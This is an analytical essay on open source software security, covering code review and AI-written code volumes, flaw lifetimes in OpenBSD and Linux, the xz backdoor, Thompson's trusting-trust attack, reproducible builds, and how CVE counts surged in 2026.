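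Thompson found evidence in favour of review by comparing whole projects on GitHub. Projects that accepted fewer changes without any review tended to have fewer reported security bugs. In projects that adopted code review partway through their history, review seemed to reduce security reports if there had been many before, although the total number of reports may have risen. Thompson estimated the security counts with a program that classified bug reports, so they exclude bugs nobody reported. Even so, a before-and-after comparison is better evidence about the effect of review than a count of how many people touched a file.

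Together, these studies weaken the case for judging a project's security by the number of people involved in it, but they give no reason to stop reviewing code.

### More code than reviewers can read

All of this assumes somebody reads the change. AI tools now let programmers produce code much faster, but people don't read faster than before.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer got accepted. By April 2026 output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company's total number of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of people reviewing changes had grown by a factor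 of only 1.5.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half of all changes continued to receive an approval with no comment, which doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

The percentages understate how much more code went without a colleague's review, because the total number of changes roughly tripled. For every 100 changes at the start, colleagues reviewed 89 and did not review 11. By the end there were about 310 changes, of which colleagues reviewed about 211 and did not review about 99. The company's staff were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number without a colleague's review was nine times as large. The typical change had also grown, from 35 lines to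 61.

Reviewers were not neglecting AI-written code in particular, but they had more to review overall. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring about ordinary bugs but much less so about security flaws, because the check for later fixes covered only 14 days, while the median OpenSSL flaw lasted more than four years. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss many defects. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

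Public code shows a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the change's author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show traces of AI. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

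The review rate for contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. Even then, these contributors were getting less review than others, and AI seems to have widened the gap.

Automated reviewers may fill part of the gap, though researchers have only begun to evaluate them, as He and colleagues note. Thompson found that the automated review services projects used before 2017 had no effect on security bugs, but those services predate today's AI models. AISLE's system did well on OpenSSL, but the company was searching a famous library whose maintainers check each report. Those are better conditions than a tool has when it comments on every change at a busy firm.

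Anyone with access can still read one of those 99 unreviewed changes next year and follow what it does line by line. Learning why a line is there may be harder. If an AI tool wrote `length > 64` and a colleague approved it without comment, perhaps nobody at the company knows what the 64 was for.

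## OpenBSD and Linux: how long flaws survive

A flaw that gets past review stays in the program until somebody finds it. If Schneier was right in 1999, people should find flaws in public code more and more often, and old flaws should become scarce. OpenBSD and Linux are good places to check. OpenBSD's developers have put security first since the 1990s and are known for auditing their own code. Linux runs on phones, servers and much of the internet, and thousands of people work on it. Both projects publish a history of their changes, so researchers can often trace a repaired flaw to the change that introduced it.

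### Does finding flaws use them up?

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether all this searching does any good. Publishing a flaw also leads to attacks on unpatched machines. Call the cost of those attacks *C*. If the finder keeps quiet instead, there is a probability *p* that an attacker finds the same flaw independently. Users then suffer a period of secret attacks, costing *S*, followed by the public ones. Publishing therefore reduces the damage only if

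*p* × (*S* + *C*) > *C*

If the secret attacks do half as much damage as the public ones, for example, *p* has to be above two thirds. *p* depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has a nearly endless supply, two people will rarely find the same one, and publishing does more harm than good.

Rescorla used 1,391 flaws from a public database to look for signs that undiscovered flaws were becoming scarcer. The rate of discovery did not clearly fall as the programs aged in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The estimate most favourable to flaw-finding was that half the flaws disappear every 2.5 years (3.5 elsewhere in the paper), but the data were also compatible with no depletion. Rescorla suggested putting less effort into finding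 flaws and more into patching and recovery.

Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there wasn't one, especially with only 39 flaws in one of the programs. The dates were also poor because they were based on the database's list of versions that each flaw affected, and people who report flaws often check only recent versions.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tried again with better dates in *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD because its developers worked hard on security. If even OpenBSD's flaws were not running out, less careful projects could hardly expect theirs to. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected every flaw reported over the next seven and a half years and fourteen further versions. For each flaw, they read the repair and searched older versions of the source code by hand to find where the faulty code had first appeared.

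They found 140 flaws, of which 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. Old code had about its expected share of the flaws, since at least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since 2.3. The developers had audited the code extensively before version 2.2 and fixed many flaws without reporting them. Some of the 87 may have entered the code between versions 2.2 and 2.3, but the audit probably missed most of them.

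The discovery of these old flaws slowed over time. People reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the rate fell from one flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. They also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in version 2.3, which would leave about 40. This second estimate is rough, because only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably.

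The disagreement with Rescorla is smaller than it looks. In a project that took unusual care, the rate of discovery halved in seven and a half years, and a decline that slow could easily go undetected in Rescorla's messier data. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports would have dropped off in the same way if researchers had lost interest in old OpenBSD code.

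People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. This is a minimum because some flaws were still undiscovered and the count starts with the release of version 2.3, although much of the code was older.

### A flaw that outlasted the audits

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, covering 263 flaws. Half of them lasted more than 477 days from release to patch, and a tenth more than 7.3 years.

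Shi and colleagues' median is about half of Ozment and Schechter's minimum, largely because the teams dated flaws differently. When in doubt, Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date. Shi and colleagues' main figures date each flaw by the newest line that the repair changed, which gives the shortest possible lifetime. For example, a 2017 repair deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines were new in version 6.2 and one dated from version 4.5. The flaw had lasted a few months at most if dated by the newest line, but more than eight years if dated by the oldest. These two ways of dating agreed for only 38% of the OpenBSD flaws.

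Shi and colleagues also found that known flaws per line of code fell with almost every version, and concluded that OpenBSD becomes more secure with time. They saw no such trend in newly written code, so today's programmers are not reliably writing safer code than their predecessors. If OpenBSD as a whole is improving, it must be because people are removing old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. But part of the fall occurs because people have had two decades to find the flaws in a version from 1998 and only months to find those in a version from 2020. Shi and colleagues make this point about the last few versions, though it applies to some degree to all of them.

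In April 2026 Anthropic published a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had found during a wider audit of important software. The flaw was in the networking code for selective acknowledgement, which lets a machine receiving data report which stretches have arrived. The sender keeps a list of the gaps so that it knows what to send again. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the beginning.

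This omission was harmless by itself, but the code that updated the list relied on the unstated assumption that a single report could never both close the last remaining gap and open a new one. Ordinary reports can't do both, but a report that exploited the missing check could. OpenBSD would then try to attach the new gap to a list entry it had just deleted, and the machine would crash. An attacker could do this remotely, although crashing a machine is less serious than taking it over.

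The flaw's age means it entered the code between the spring of 1998 and the spring of 1999. That was after the first big audit, but OpenBSD's developers have since gone through the whole code base by hand, and outsiders have searched it for a quarter of a century. The flaw probably lasted because neither half looks dangerous. A reader who noticed the missing check could have rightly concluded that a strange starting point did no harm there, and a reader of the list code that normal traffic would never produce the bad case. Someone had to connect the two to see the flaw, and no user ever had a crash to report.

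The flaw was in OpenBSD for all or nearly all of the years that both studies cover, but neither counts it, because nobody had found it yet. Every study of flaw lifetimes is limited in this way, because it misses the flaws that are hardest to find.

### 125,183 repairs in Linux

The Linux figures cover far more cases. When kernel developers fix a bug, they are supposed to add a "Fixes" tag naming the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured the time between the bug-introducing change and the fix in 125,183 such pairs. The average was 2.1 years and the median 0.7. Developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year, while 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

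The longest-lived bug, a buffer overflow in a tool for configuring network hardware, lasted 20.7 years, almost exactly the longest lifetime Qu's method could record. The project moved its code to a new system in April 2005 without its earlier history, so every older bug appears to date from that day. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, counted 355 repairs of bugs traced to the new system's first entry, and some of those bugs must be older.

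Qu calls the records vulnerabilities, but most are bugs that nobody has shown an attacker could use. Only 158 mention a CVE number, about one in 800. That undercounts the security flaws, because the kernel project usually assigns CVE numbers after a fix is made, and it has issued thousands since 2024. The tags also cover only about 28% of the changes that mention fixing something.

One bug that Qu describes in detail lasted 19 years. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using a piece of memory and frees it when the count reaches zero. In 2006 a developer fixing a different bug in the network filtering code removed a line that lowered this count. After that, the kernel could count the same use twice and never free the memory. The 2025 fix added one condition, `if (ct != last)`. Anyone could have read those few lines, but reproducing the fault required running a particular test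 in a loop for about 20 minutes.

Bug lifetimes vary widely within the kernel, although all of its code is equally public. Bugs in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and industrial machines, lasted 4.2 years on average. Graphics bugs lasted 1.4 years, and bugs in BPF, a way of running small programs inside the kernel, lasted 1.1. Qu attributes the difference to testing, since graphics and BPF have dedicated fuzzing while few people test the CAN drivers. This is plausible, though the age of the code may matter too, because bugs in new code can't have lasted long. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two things happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average.

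Qu reports in *Who Writes the Bugs?* (2026) that bugs fixed by the developers who introduced them lasted 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years for other bugs. Qu concludes that developers should stay responsible for their code. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because developers are most likely to fix their own bugs while they are still working on the code, and may have left by the time a ten-year-old bug is found.

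### Why recent bugs look short-lived

Qu's most encouraging result is that people seem to be finding bugs faster. Developers fixed none of the known bugs from 2010 within a year, but they fixed 31% of those from 2014, 54% from 2018 and 69% from 2022. Qu calls the share found within a year a fairer comparison than average lifetime, which fell from 9.9 years to 0.8. Qu warns that the averages are misleading because a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years.

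That share has the same problem, however, because it is a share of the bugs found so far. Suppose that programmers introduce exactly 100 bugs on the first day of every year and that nothing ever improves. People always find 50 of them after six months, 22 after two and a half years, 21 after six years and 7 after twelve. At the start of 2026, a researcher would see this:

| Year introduced | Found so far | Found within a year | Apparent share | Apparent average lifetime |
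|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2.9 years |
| 2018 | 93 | 50 | 54% | 2.2 years |
| 2022 | 72 | 50 | 69% | 1.1 years |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0.5 years |

The numbers are invented to match Qu's percentages for 2018 and 2022. They show that the percentage could rise from 54% to 69% without anyone getting better at finding bugs, because the 28 bugs from 2022 that take longest to find are still in the code and so are missing from the total.

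In OpenBSD 2.3, for example, people found 16 flaws within about a year of its release. After four years they knew of 59, so the share found in the first year would have been 27%. By the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, later discoveries had raised the total to 87 and lowered that share to 18%. Rescorla had pointed out the same bias in 2004, so he compared flaws introduced in the same year.

The 0% for 2010 has a different cause. According to Corbet, developers began using the present form of the Fixes tag in October 2013. Qu's data could include only bugs fixed after that, which excludes any 2010 bug fixed within a year, so the figure had to be about zero however quickly developers fixed bugs. The 31% for 2014 is probably too low as well, since few developers used the tag at first.

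That leaves 2018 and 2022. For both, the number of bugs found within a year of being introduced is final, because that period is long over. Qu's percentages give about 6,100 such bugs for 2018 and 7,700 for 2022, an increase of about a quarter. If programmers introduced equally many bugs in the two years, that is a real improvement.

Of 9,876 repairs from 2025, about 1,900 were for bugs at least five years old. If the bugs introduced in 2022 eventually produce as many late discoveries, the share of them found within a year will fall from 69% to about 59%. The 2018 figure will also fall, but by less, because more of its late discoveries have already happened. By this rough estimate, perhaps half of the 15-point gain would remain.

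Even this improvement may be overstated. Corbet thinks developers have almost certainly become more disciplined about adding tags, which makes quick repairs more visible in later years. Some improvement is still likely. Qu lists the fuzzer Syzkaller first among the probable causes. It has been running on the kernel since 2015, and tools that detect memory errors as they happen are now used alongside it. Qu also mentions that more people are reviewing code, but the data can't separate the effect of review from that of the tools.

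Corbet asked whether kernel developers were fixing bugs faster than they introduced them. By a simple count of tags, they had been since version 5.1, but the number of known bugs in recent versions was bound to rise as people found more of them. Older versions, whose counts had settled, had each introduced some 1,200 to 1,400 bugs that developers fixed in later versions. Corbet thought the kernel might well have begun to improve, but could only guess at the reasons.

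### Hidden for years, repaired in weeks

Two survival analyses by overlapping teams give very different figures for how long published flaws last. Survival analysis is a method from medicine for estimating how long something lasts when some cases are still unfinished. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 22,700 published flaws in 9,800 open source projects, using data up to 2022. It found a median of 34 days between the first public appearance of a flaw's CVE number and the repair, leaving out repairs that took longer than a year. The figure therefore measures how long projects take to repair a flaw that somebody has already found.

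GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) reports that flaws in the open source packages it covers often went undetected for more than four years, but were typically repaired in just over four weeks once identified. OpenSSL's median of 4.14 years is similar to the first figure. Readable source code may help with repair, as it helped Google with Heartbleed, but most of the delay comes before a flaw is identified.

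*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) measures how long Linux flaws lasted from the change that introduced them to their repair. It covers 6,464 CVEs issued since the kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024. The median time to repair was 5.4 years, and more than 89% of cases took over a year. Flaws rated "critical" were not repaired faster than the rest.

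The median of 5.4 years is nearly eight times Qu's, and much of the gap comes from how flaws were counted. The kernel project maintains several old versions at once for users who can't upgrade, and the researchers counted a flaw separately in each of the six versions they studied. A flaw from 2010 could appear six times, while one that arrived with the newest version appears once, so old flaws count for more in the median. The researchers also measured each flaw's lifetime until the repair reached the old version, which can be well after developers have repaired the main one. The median was 3.0 years in the newest of the six versions and 7.3 in the oldest. The CVEs also date from a period when people were working through a backlog of old bugs.

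Even 3.0 years is more than four times Qu's median for bugs of all kinds. Some of that difference is probably real, since flaws seldom show up in normal use. But the kernel project defines "flaw" broadly, giving a CVE number to almost any fix for a weakness, so the figures don't cleanly separate flaws from harmless bugs.

The median repair added four lines and removed two, while the median change that introduced a flaw added 56 lines, and some added many thousands. Two of the researchers, an operating systems engineer and a security engineer, read 23 of the large changes closely. Most were new drivers, new features or reorganisations of existing code. They had generally been written with care and reviewed, and the flaws were in unusual cases that neither the programmers nor the reviewers had thought of.

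## The xz backdoor: code written to pass review

Heartbleed and the long-lived Linux bugs were, as far as anyone knows, mistakes, and the programmers responsible would have welcomed a reviewer who spotted them. An attacker who contributes code wants the harmful part to go unnoticed and can put it where reviewers seldom look. In early 2024, somebody nearly got a backdoor into several of the most widely used versions of Linux this way.

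### A helpful stranger

The program xz compresses files, and its library, liblzma, lets other programs do the same. Lasse Collin designed the file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and in October 2021 he was still maintaining the code as an unpaid hobby. That month someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox used public emails and the record of changes to reconstruct what happened next.

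Jia Tan kept sending useful patches. From April 2022, people using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly, and pressed Collin to hand it over to someone else. Collin replied that he had little capacity for the work because of long-term mental health problems. Kumar and Ens seem to have left no other trace online, so the attacker probably invented them.

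By the end of June, Collin called Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. By December, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release. Jia Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open source programs. In July, Jia Tan changed the version that Google fuzzed, turning off a feature that the backdoor would later need. Cox notes that this change may have been innocent.

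Most attacks of this kind slip harmful code past a maintainer, but O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* points out that the xz attacker became one. Jia Tan was then one of the two people doing whatever review the project did.

### What the repository left out

The backdoor targeted ssh, the program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Ssh does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) had modified it to report to systemd, which starts and supervises other programs. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, so code from a compression library ran inside the program that controls logins. The backdoor replaced a function that ssh uses to check a visitor's key. Anyone with the attacker's key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

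Jia Tan delivered the backdoor in two pieces, starting on 23 February 2024 with several new test files added to the repository, the public store of the project's source code and its history. Developers test a compression library on damaged and unusual files, and xz's documentation had long explained that many of these were made by hand and had no more readable version. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) describes how two of the new files contained the backdoor, compressed and scrambled. The backdoor was already compiled into machine instructions, so its source code was never public.

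A build file in the release activated the hidden code. Many projects publish each version as a tarball, a single archive of source files to which they add automatically generated build instructions. Jia Tan published the tarball for version 5.6.0 the next day, with an altered build file that was not in the repository. The file unpacked the hidden code and joined it to liblzma only if someone used the tarball to build a Debian or Red Hat-style package on a common type of Linux machine.

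Someone could therefore have read and understood every line of source code in the repository without finding the attack. According to Collin's page *xz backdoor*, the test files were harmless without the trigger, which never entered the repository. The trigger was in the release tarball's build file, which was also public and written in plain text. Cox judged the changes to that file plausible enough to get past anyone who checked. The release was auditable, but for five weeks nobody reported a significant difference between it and the repository.

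One piece of apparent sabotage did go through the repository in readable form. To find out whether a machine supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do, the xz build tries to compile a test program. On 28 February Jia Tan added a subtle typo that stopped the test program from compiling, so the check always failed and every build left the protection out. The record lists Collin as having accepted the change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, though Jia Tan could have forged the entry. Even a reviewer who noticed the typo would have had good reason to think it was an accident.

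### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database programmer at Microsoft, noticed that ssh logins on some Debian machines were using too much processor time. A refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects misuse of memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, posted on 29 March, Freund (2024) reported first suspecting Debian's own package, but the xz tarball turned out to contain a line that was not in the project's repository.

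The attacker had made mistakes too. The backdoor caused the delay by searching slowly through the program's memory for the function to replace. The Valgrind errors had already appeared in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a fix that did nothing useful, then replaced the test files with corrected ones and said the new files would be easier to reproduce.

Linus's law applies only once there is a symptom to investigate. The xz backdoor produced one, unlike Heartbleed. Freund then traced it mostly by examining the running program, with tools that also work on closed software. Access to the source mattered more at the next step, when comparing the tarball with the repository showed that the backdoor came from the xz project and not from Debian.

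Other people quickly supplied the rest of the analysis. Freund, who said he had no expertise in security, already attached to his announcement a copy of the injected code that Florian Weimer had isolated and a detection script by Vegard Nossum. A day later Solar Designer (2024) posted Gynvael Coldwind's detailed analysis of the hidden scripts to the same mailing list. Cox's walkthrough appeared on 2 April, four days after the announcement.

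Freund's warning came 34 days after the release of 5.6.0, when the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including the Fedora 40 beta and Debian's testing branch. The day before the warning, Jia Tan had asked Ubuntu to adopt the newest version. As part of a routine clean-up, systemd's developers had also accepted a change that would have stopped their library from loading liblzma. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack, so the attacker may have had little time left even without Freund's warning.

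Freund might never have looked if the search through memory had been faster, so his discovery doesn't show that open projects catch most backdoors. Cox describes xz as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open source software, but the number of undetected attacks is unknown.

### Thompson's compiler

The attacker exploited a difference between the code in the repository and the code in the tarball. A similar gap exists between any source code and the compiled program that a machine runs. Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, traces worries about planted backdoors to a 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, gave the best-known account of the problem in a 1983 lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

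Thompson altered a C compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password while compiling it. The login program's source code stayed clean. Anyone reading the compiler's source could still have seen the trick, so Thompson added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could delete both alterations from it. From then on, clean compiler source produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

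A compiler altered in the same way could leave the length check out of `store_name` while the line `if (length > 64) return ERROR;` remained in the source. Thompson's moral, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), was that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. The attack also works in practice. Cox revisited it forty years after the lecture, using Thompson's original code, in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

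Schneier wrote in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) that specialists had long assumed there was no defence. He then described one, diverse double-compiling, developed by David Wheeler, who later examined why tools had missed Heartbleed. Suppose a project distrusts its compiler, A, but has A's source code.

1. It compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result, A1, contains different machine instructions from A, because B translates programs differently, but it should behave as the source prescribes.
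2. It uses A1 to compile the same source again, which produces A2.
3. It compares A2 with A. If A really came from its source, the two should be identical, because compilers with the same behaviour have translated the same text. If A contains Thompson's trick, A2 will lack it and the files will differ.

The project only has to trust that B contains no code that recognises A's source and inserts the same backdoor. The comparison also requires that a compiler always produce the same output from the same source. Even then, a match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read that source.

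### Rebuilding to check

Reproducible builds apply the same idea to ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if compiling the same source twice under the same conditions gives bit-for-bit identical files. Independent groups can rebuild a program and confirm that the published version came from the published source. Many builds fail this test for mundane reasons, such as including the time of compilation in the program.

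Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because everyone who built from Jia Tan's tarball under the same conditions would have got the same compromised library. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposed building xz from both the tarball and the repository, then comparing the results. In Malka's trial, the library was 258 kilobytes when built from the tarball and 210 when built from the repository.

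Malka got that difference only by imitating a Red Hat-style build. Under the normal settings of NixOS, a distribution the attacker had not targeted, the backdoor stayed inactive and the two libraries were identical. The check would have had to run on Debian or Fedora to work. Comparing the source files is of limited use, because tarballs legitimately differ from repositories. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers the difference a feature because the extra files in a tarball save people work.

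Debian has gone furthest in making rebuilding routine. Since 9 May 2026, its release team has blocked new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reports that 23,731 of the packages that run on any type of processor passed at that point and 414 failed, a success rate of 98.3%. The Reproducible Builds project separately tested packages for ordinary PCs and found a rate of 95.4%. Fedora put its own figure at about 90% when it proposed a goal of 99%.

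Python's public package collection, PyPI, is far behind. In a study by Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases, summarised in the Reproducible Builds project's July 2026 report, two automatic rebuilding tools produced exact copies only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless. The rates rose to 60.2% and 78.9% when the researchers ignored differences that do not affect what a package does and considered only rebuilds from equivalent source. Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python still has no defined way to make a reproducible build.

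Software can also stop being reproducible. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app collection F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. Only 83% could still be built, and most of the failures occurred because other software the apps needed had disappeared. Of the versions that could be built, 94% matched the originals, so anyone can still fully verify about 78% of the total.

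Somebody has to check a reproducible program, just as somebody has to check an auditable one. In 2023 Cox wrote that approximately no one checked whether the programs Linux distributions supply match their source. Debian's continuous rebuilding has changed that for one large distribution.

### Deceptive patches

A program that matches its source exactly is still insecure if the source contains a deliberate security flaw. In 2021 two researchers at the University of Minnesota described an experiment in which they had sent Linux kernel developers a handful of small patches under false names. They called these patches hypocrite commits. Each appeared to repair a minor fault but was meant to supply the last condition needed for a security flaw. The flaw depended on code outside the patch, so a reviewer who read only the changed lines would have had trouble seeing it. The researchers said they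 had warned the developers before anyone could add the patches to Linux.

Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without their consent and wasted their time. After more dubious patches arrived from the university in April 2021, a senior maintainer blocked its contributions and developers rechecked its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They had presented the experiment as proof that the method was feasible, but the developers who investigated concluded that reviewers had rejected or ignored the harmful patches.

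The experiment included too few patches to show how often reviewers catch deception. The argument behind it is stronger than the data. An attacker can choose a kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss and, if a reviewer still objects, apologise for the mistake and try again elsewhere.

### Letting strangers in

Open source projects are exposed to such attempts because they accept work from people they have never met. Jia Tan needed two years of competent work and an overworked maintainer, but no job interview or proof of identity. A company can at least check whom it hires. But an open source project can accept strangers' work without giving them control of its releases, so the weakness is more in how projects admit contributors than in the readable code.

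Closing the source does not remove the danger either. Cannon cites SolarWinds, which sold closed-source network-management software. Intruders altered its product during the build, and customers installed the tampered updates for months in 2020 before one of them, a security firm, discovered the attack while investigating its own break-in. The xz backdoor lasted only five weeks, but two cases are too few to show which kind of software is safer, especially since Freund's discovery depended so much on luck.

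Openness made the clearest difference after the discovery. Outsiders could inspect the tarball, the test files and every change made under the name Jia Tan without waiting for an explanation from the xz project, where the attacker was one of two maintainers. Collin worked out that removing the malicious files from the project's history would mean dropping only eight changes. He published review notes and clean releases on 29 May 2024, two months after Freund's warning.

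## Published flaw counts, and open code against closed

Two attacks are too few to compare open software with closed, but the CVE list covers both and has hundreds of thousands of entries. For two decades, people have counted those entries to argue that one kind is safer. Ford objected that such counts also reflect how hard people search for flaws. That objection matters more now because both searching and reporting changed a great deal in 2026.

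### From 20,000 entries a year to 100,000

The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a public dataset, add up to these yearly totals:

| Year | CVE entries published | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19,862 | |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

Other counts differ slightly. Gamblin's total for 2024, for example, is 40,009. The full CVE list only reached 100,000 entries in 2018, which Rapid7 marked with *CVE 100K by the Numbers* (2018). In 2026, people added more than 100,000 entries in eleven months.

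Epoch AI's monthly figure rose from 4,275 in January to 12,252 in August and 17,223 in November. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on work by Google's threat researchers, gives 5,045 for January and 10,740 for August. Between those two months, the first count nearly tripled and the second more than doubled. In late September CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, put the year's total at more than 67,000, and experts expected it to reach 96,000 by the end of December. Two counts had passed that forecast by mid-November. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, the security company VulnCheck counted its 100,000th entry of the year on 13 November, and another counter stood at 97,664 the next morning.

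Half of the entries from October 2026 are rated high or critical in severity, compared with 41% a year earlier, so the extra entries are not mostly trivial. However, the rating usually comes from whoever issued the entry's number.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching with AI. The timing makes that plausible, but few entries can be traced to AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's programme for securing important software with 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher could link 1,061 flaws to AI for the first half of the year, about 3% of the entries Epoch AI counted in those months. Finders do not have to say whether they used AI, so the true share could be far higher.

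### What goes into a count

The number of entries published for a program is roughly the number of flaws in it, times the share found, times the number of entries per flaw found. Suppose program A has 1,000 flaws. Hardly anyone looks for them, so only 2% are found, and the vendor groups ten repairs into each entry. Program B has 200 flaws, but researchers find 30% and publish each one separately. A gets two entries and B gets 60, although A has five times as many flaws.

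Linux shows how much the last factor matters, because the kernel's developers issue CVE numbers freely, on the principle that any bug could be a security bug. Epoch AI warns that the kernel's thousands of entries swelled the totals for 2024 and 2025. According to The Stack, the kernel had more entries than any other product in 2025, ahead of Windows 10. Differences in reporting policy therefore affect any comparison of the two systems by these figures.

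In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began publishing a separate CVE number for each memory error its own staff find, in anticipation of a possible change to the CVE rules. It used to group these errors under a single number. If staff find 40 such errors before a release, the new policy produces 40 entries where the old one produced one, for the same browser. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that vendors don't have to request a number for flaws they find internally. This probably makes open code look worse than closed, because a company can quietly repair a closed program, whereas anyone can read an open project's repair and request a number for it.

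Some CVE entries do not describe a separate flaw. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compared the 48,175 entries published in 2025 with the 44,146 flaws that VulnDB, a commercial database, recorded for that year. VulnDB covers every CVE entry and many flaws that have none, so Jericho concluded that at least 4,000 of the entries were not distinct flaws newly disclosed that year. Some described older flaws, and others were duplicates. Researchers can get several CVE numbers for one mistake by reporting it in several near-identical copies of a hobby program. Home routers are another common source of duplicates, because two people may describe the same flaw so differently that even experienced analysts miss the match.

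Jericho wrote this for Flashpoint, the company that sells VulnDB, and had a commercial reason to find fault with the free CVE list. But the two sources do disagree badly. From 2021 to 2022, VulnDB's yearly count fell by 591, while Epoch AI's count of CVE entries rose by 4,785. Someone could have used the first count to argue that software security was improving slightly, or the second to argue that it was getting much worse.

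Rapid7 called it "just silly" to compare technologies by these counts, because people record flaws when they happen to notice them or when a researcher takes an interest in a particular product. The jump in 2026 strengthens that objection. Most of the software in use in November already existed in January, but people were publishing four times as many flaws a month.

### Flaws that attackers use

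Attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, and those are closer to what users care about. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both published and attacked in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Over the same periods, Epoch AI's count of published flaws rose by 79%, from about 3,980 a month to 7,110. Based on the two sources combined, attackers used about 0.27% of the flaws published in 2025 and 0.25% of those published in the first eight months of 2026. The second figure will rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws published in the summer.

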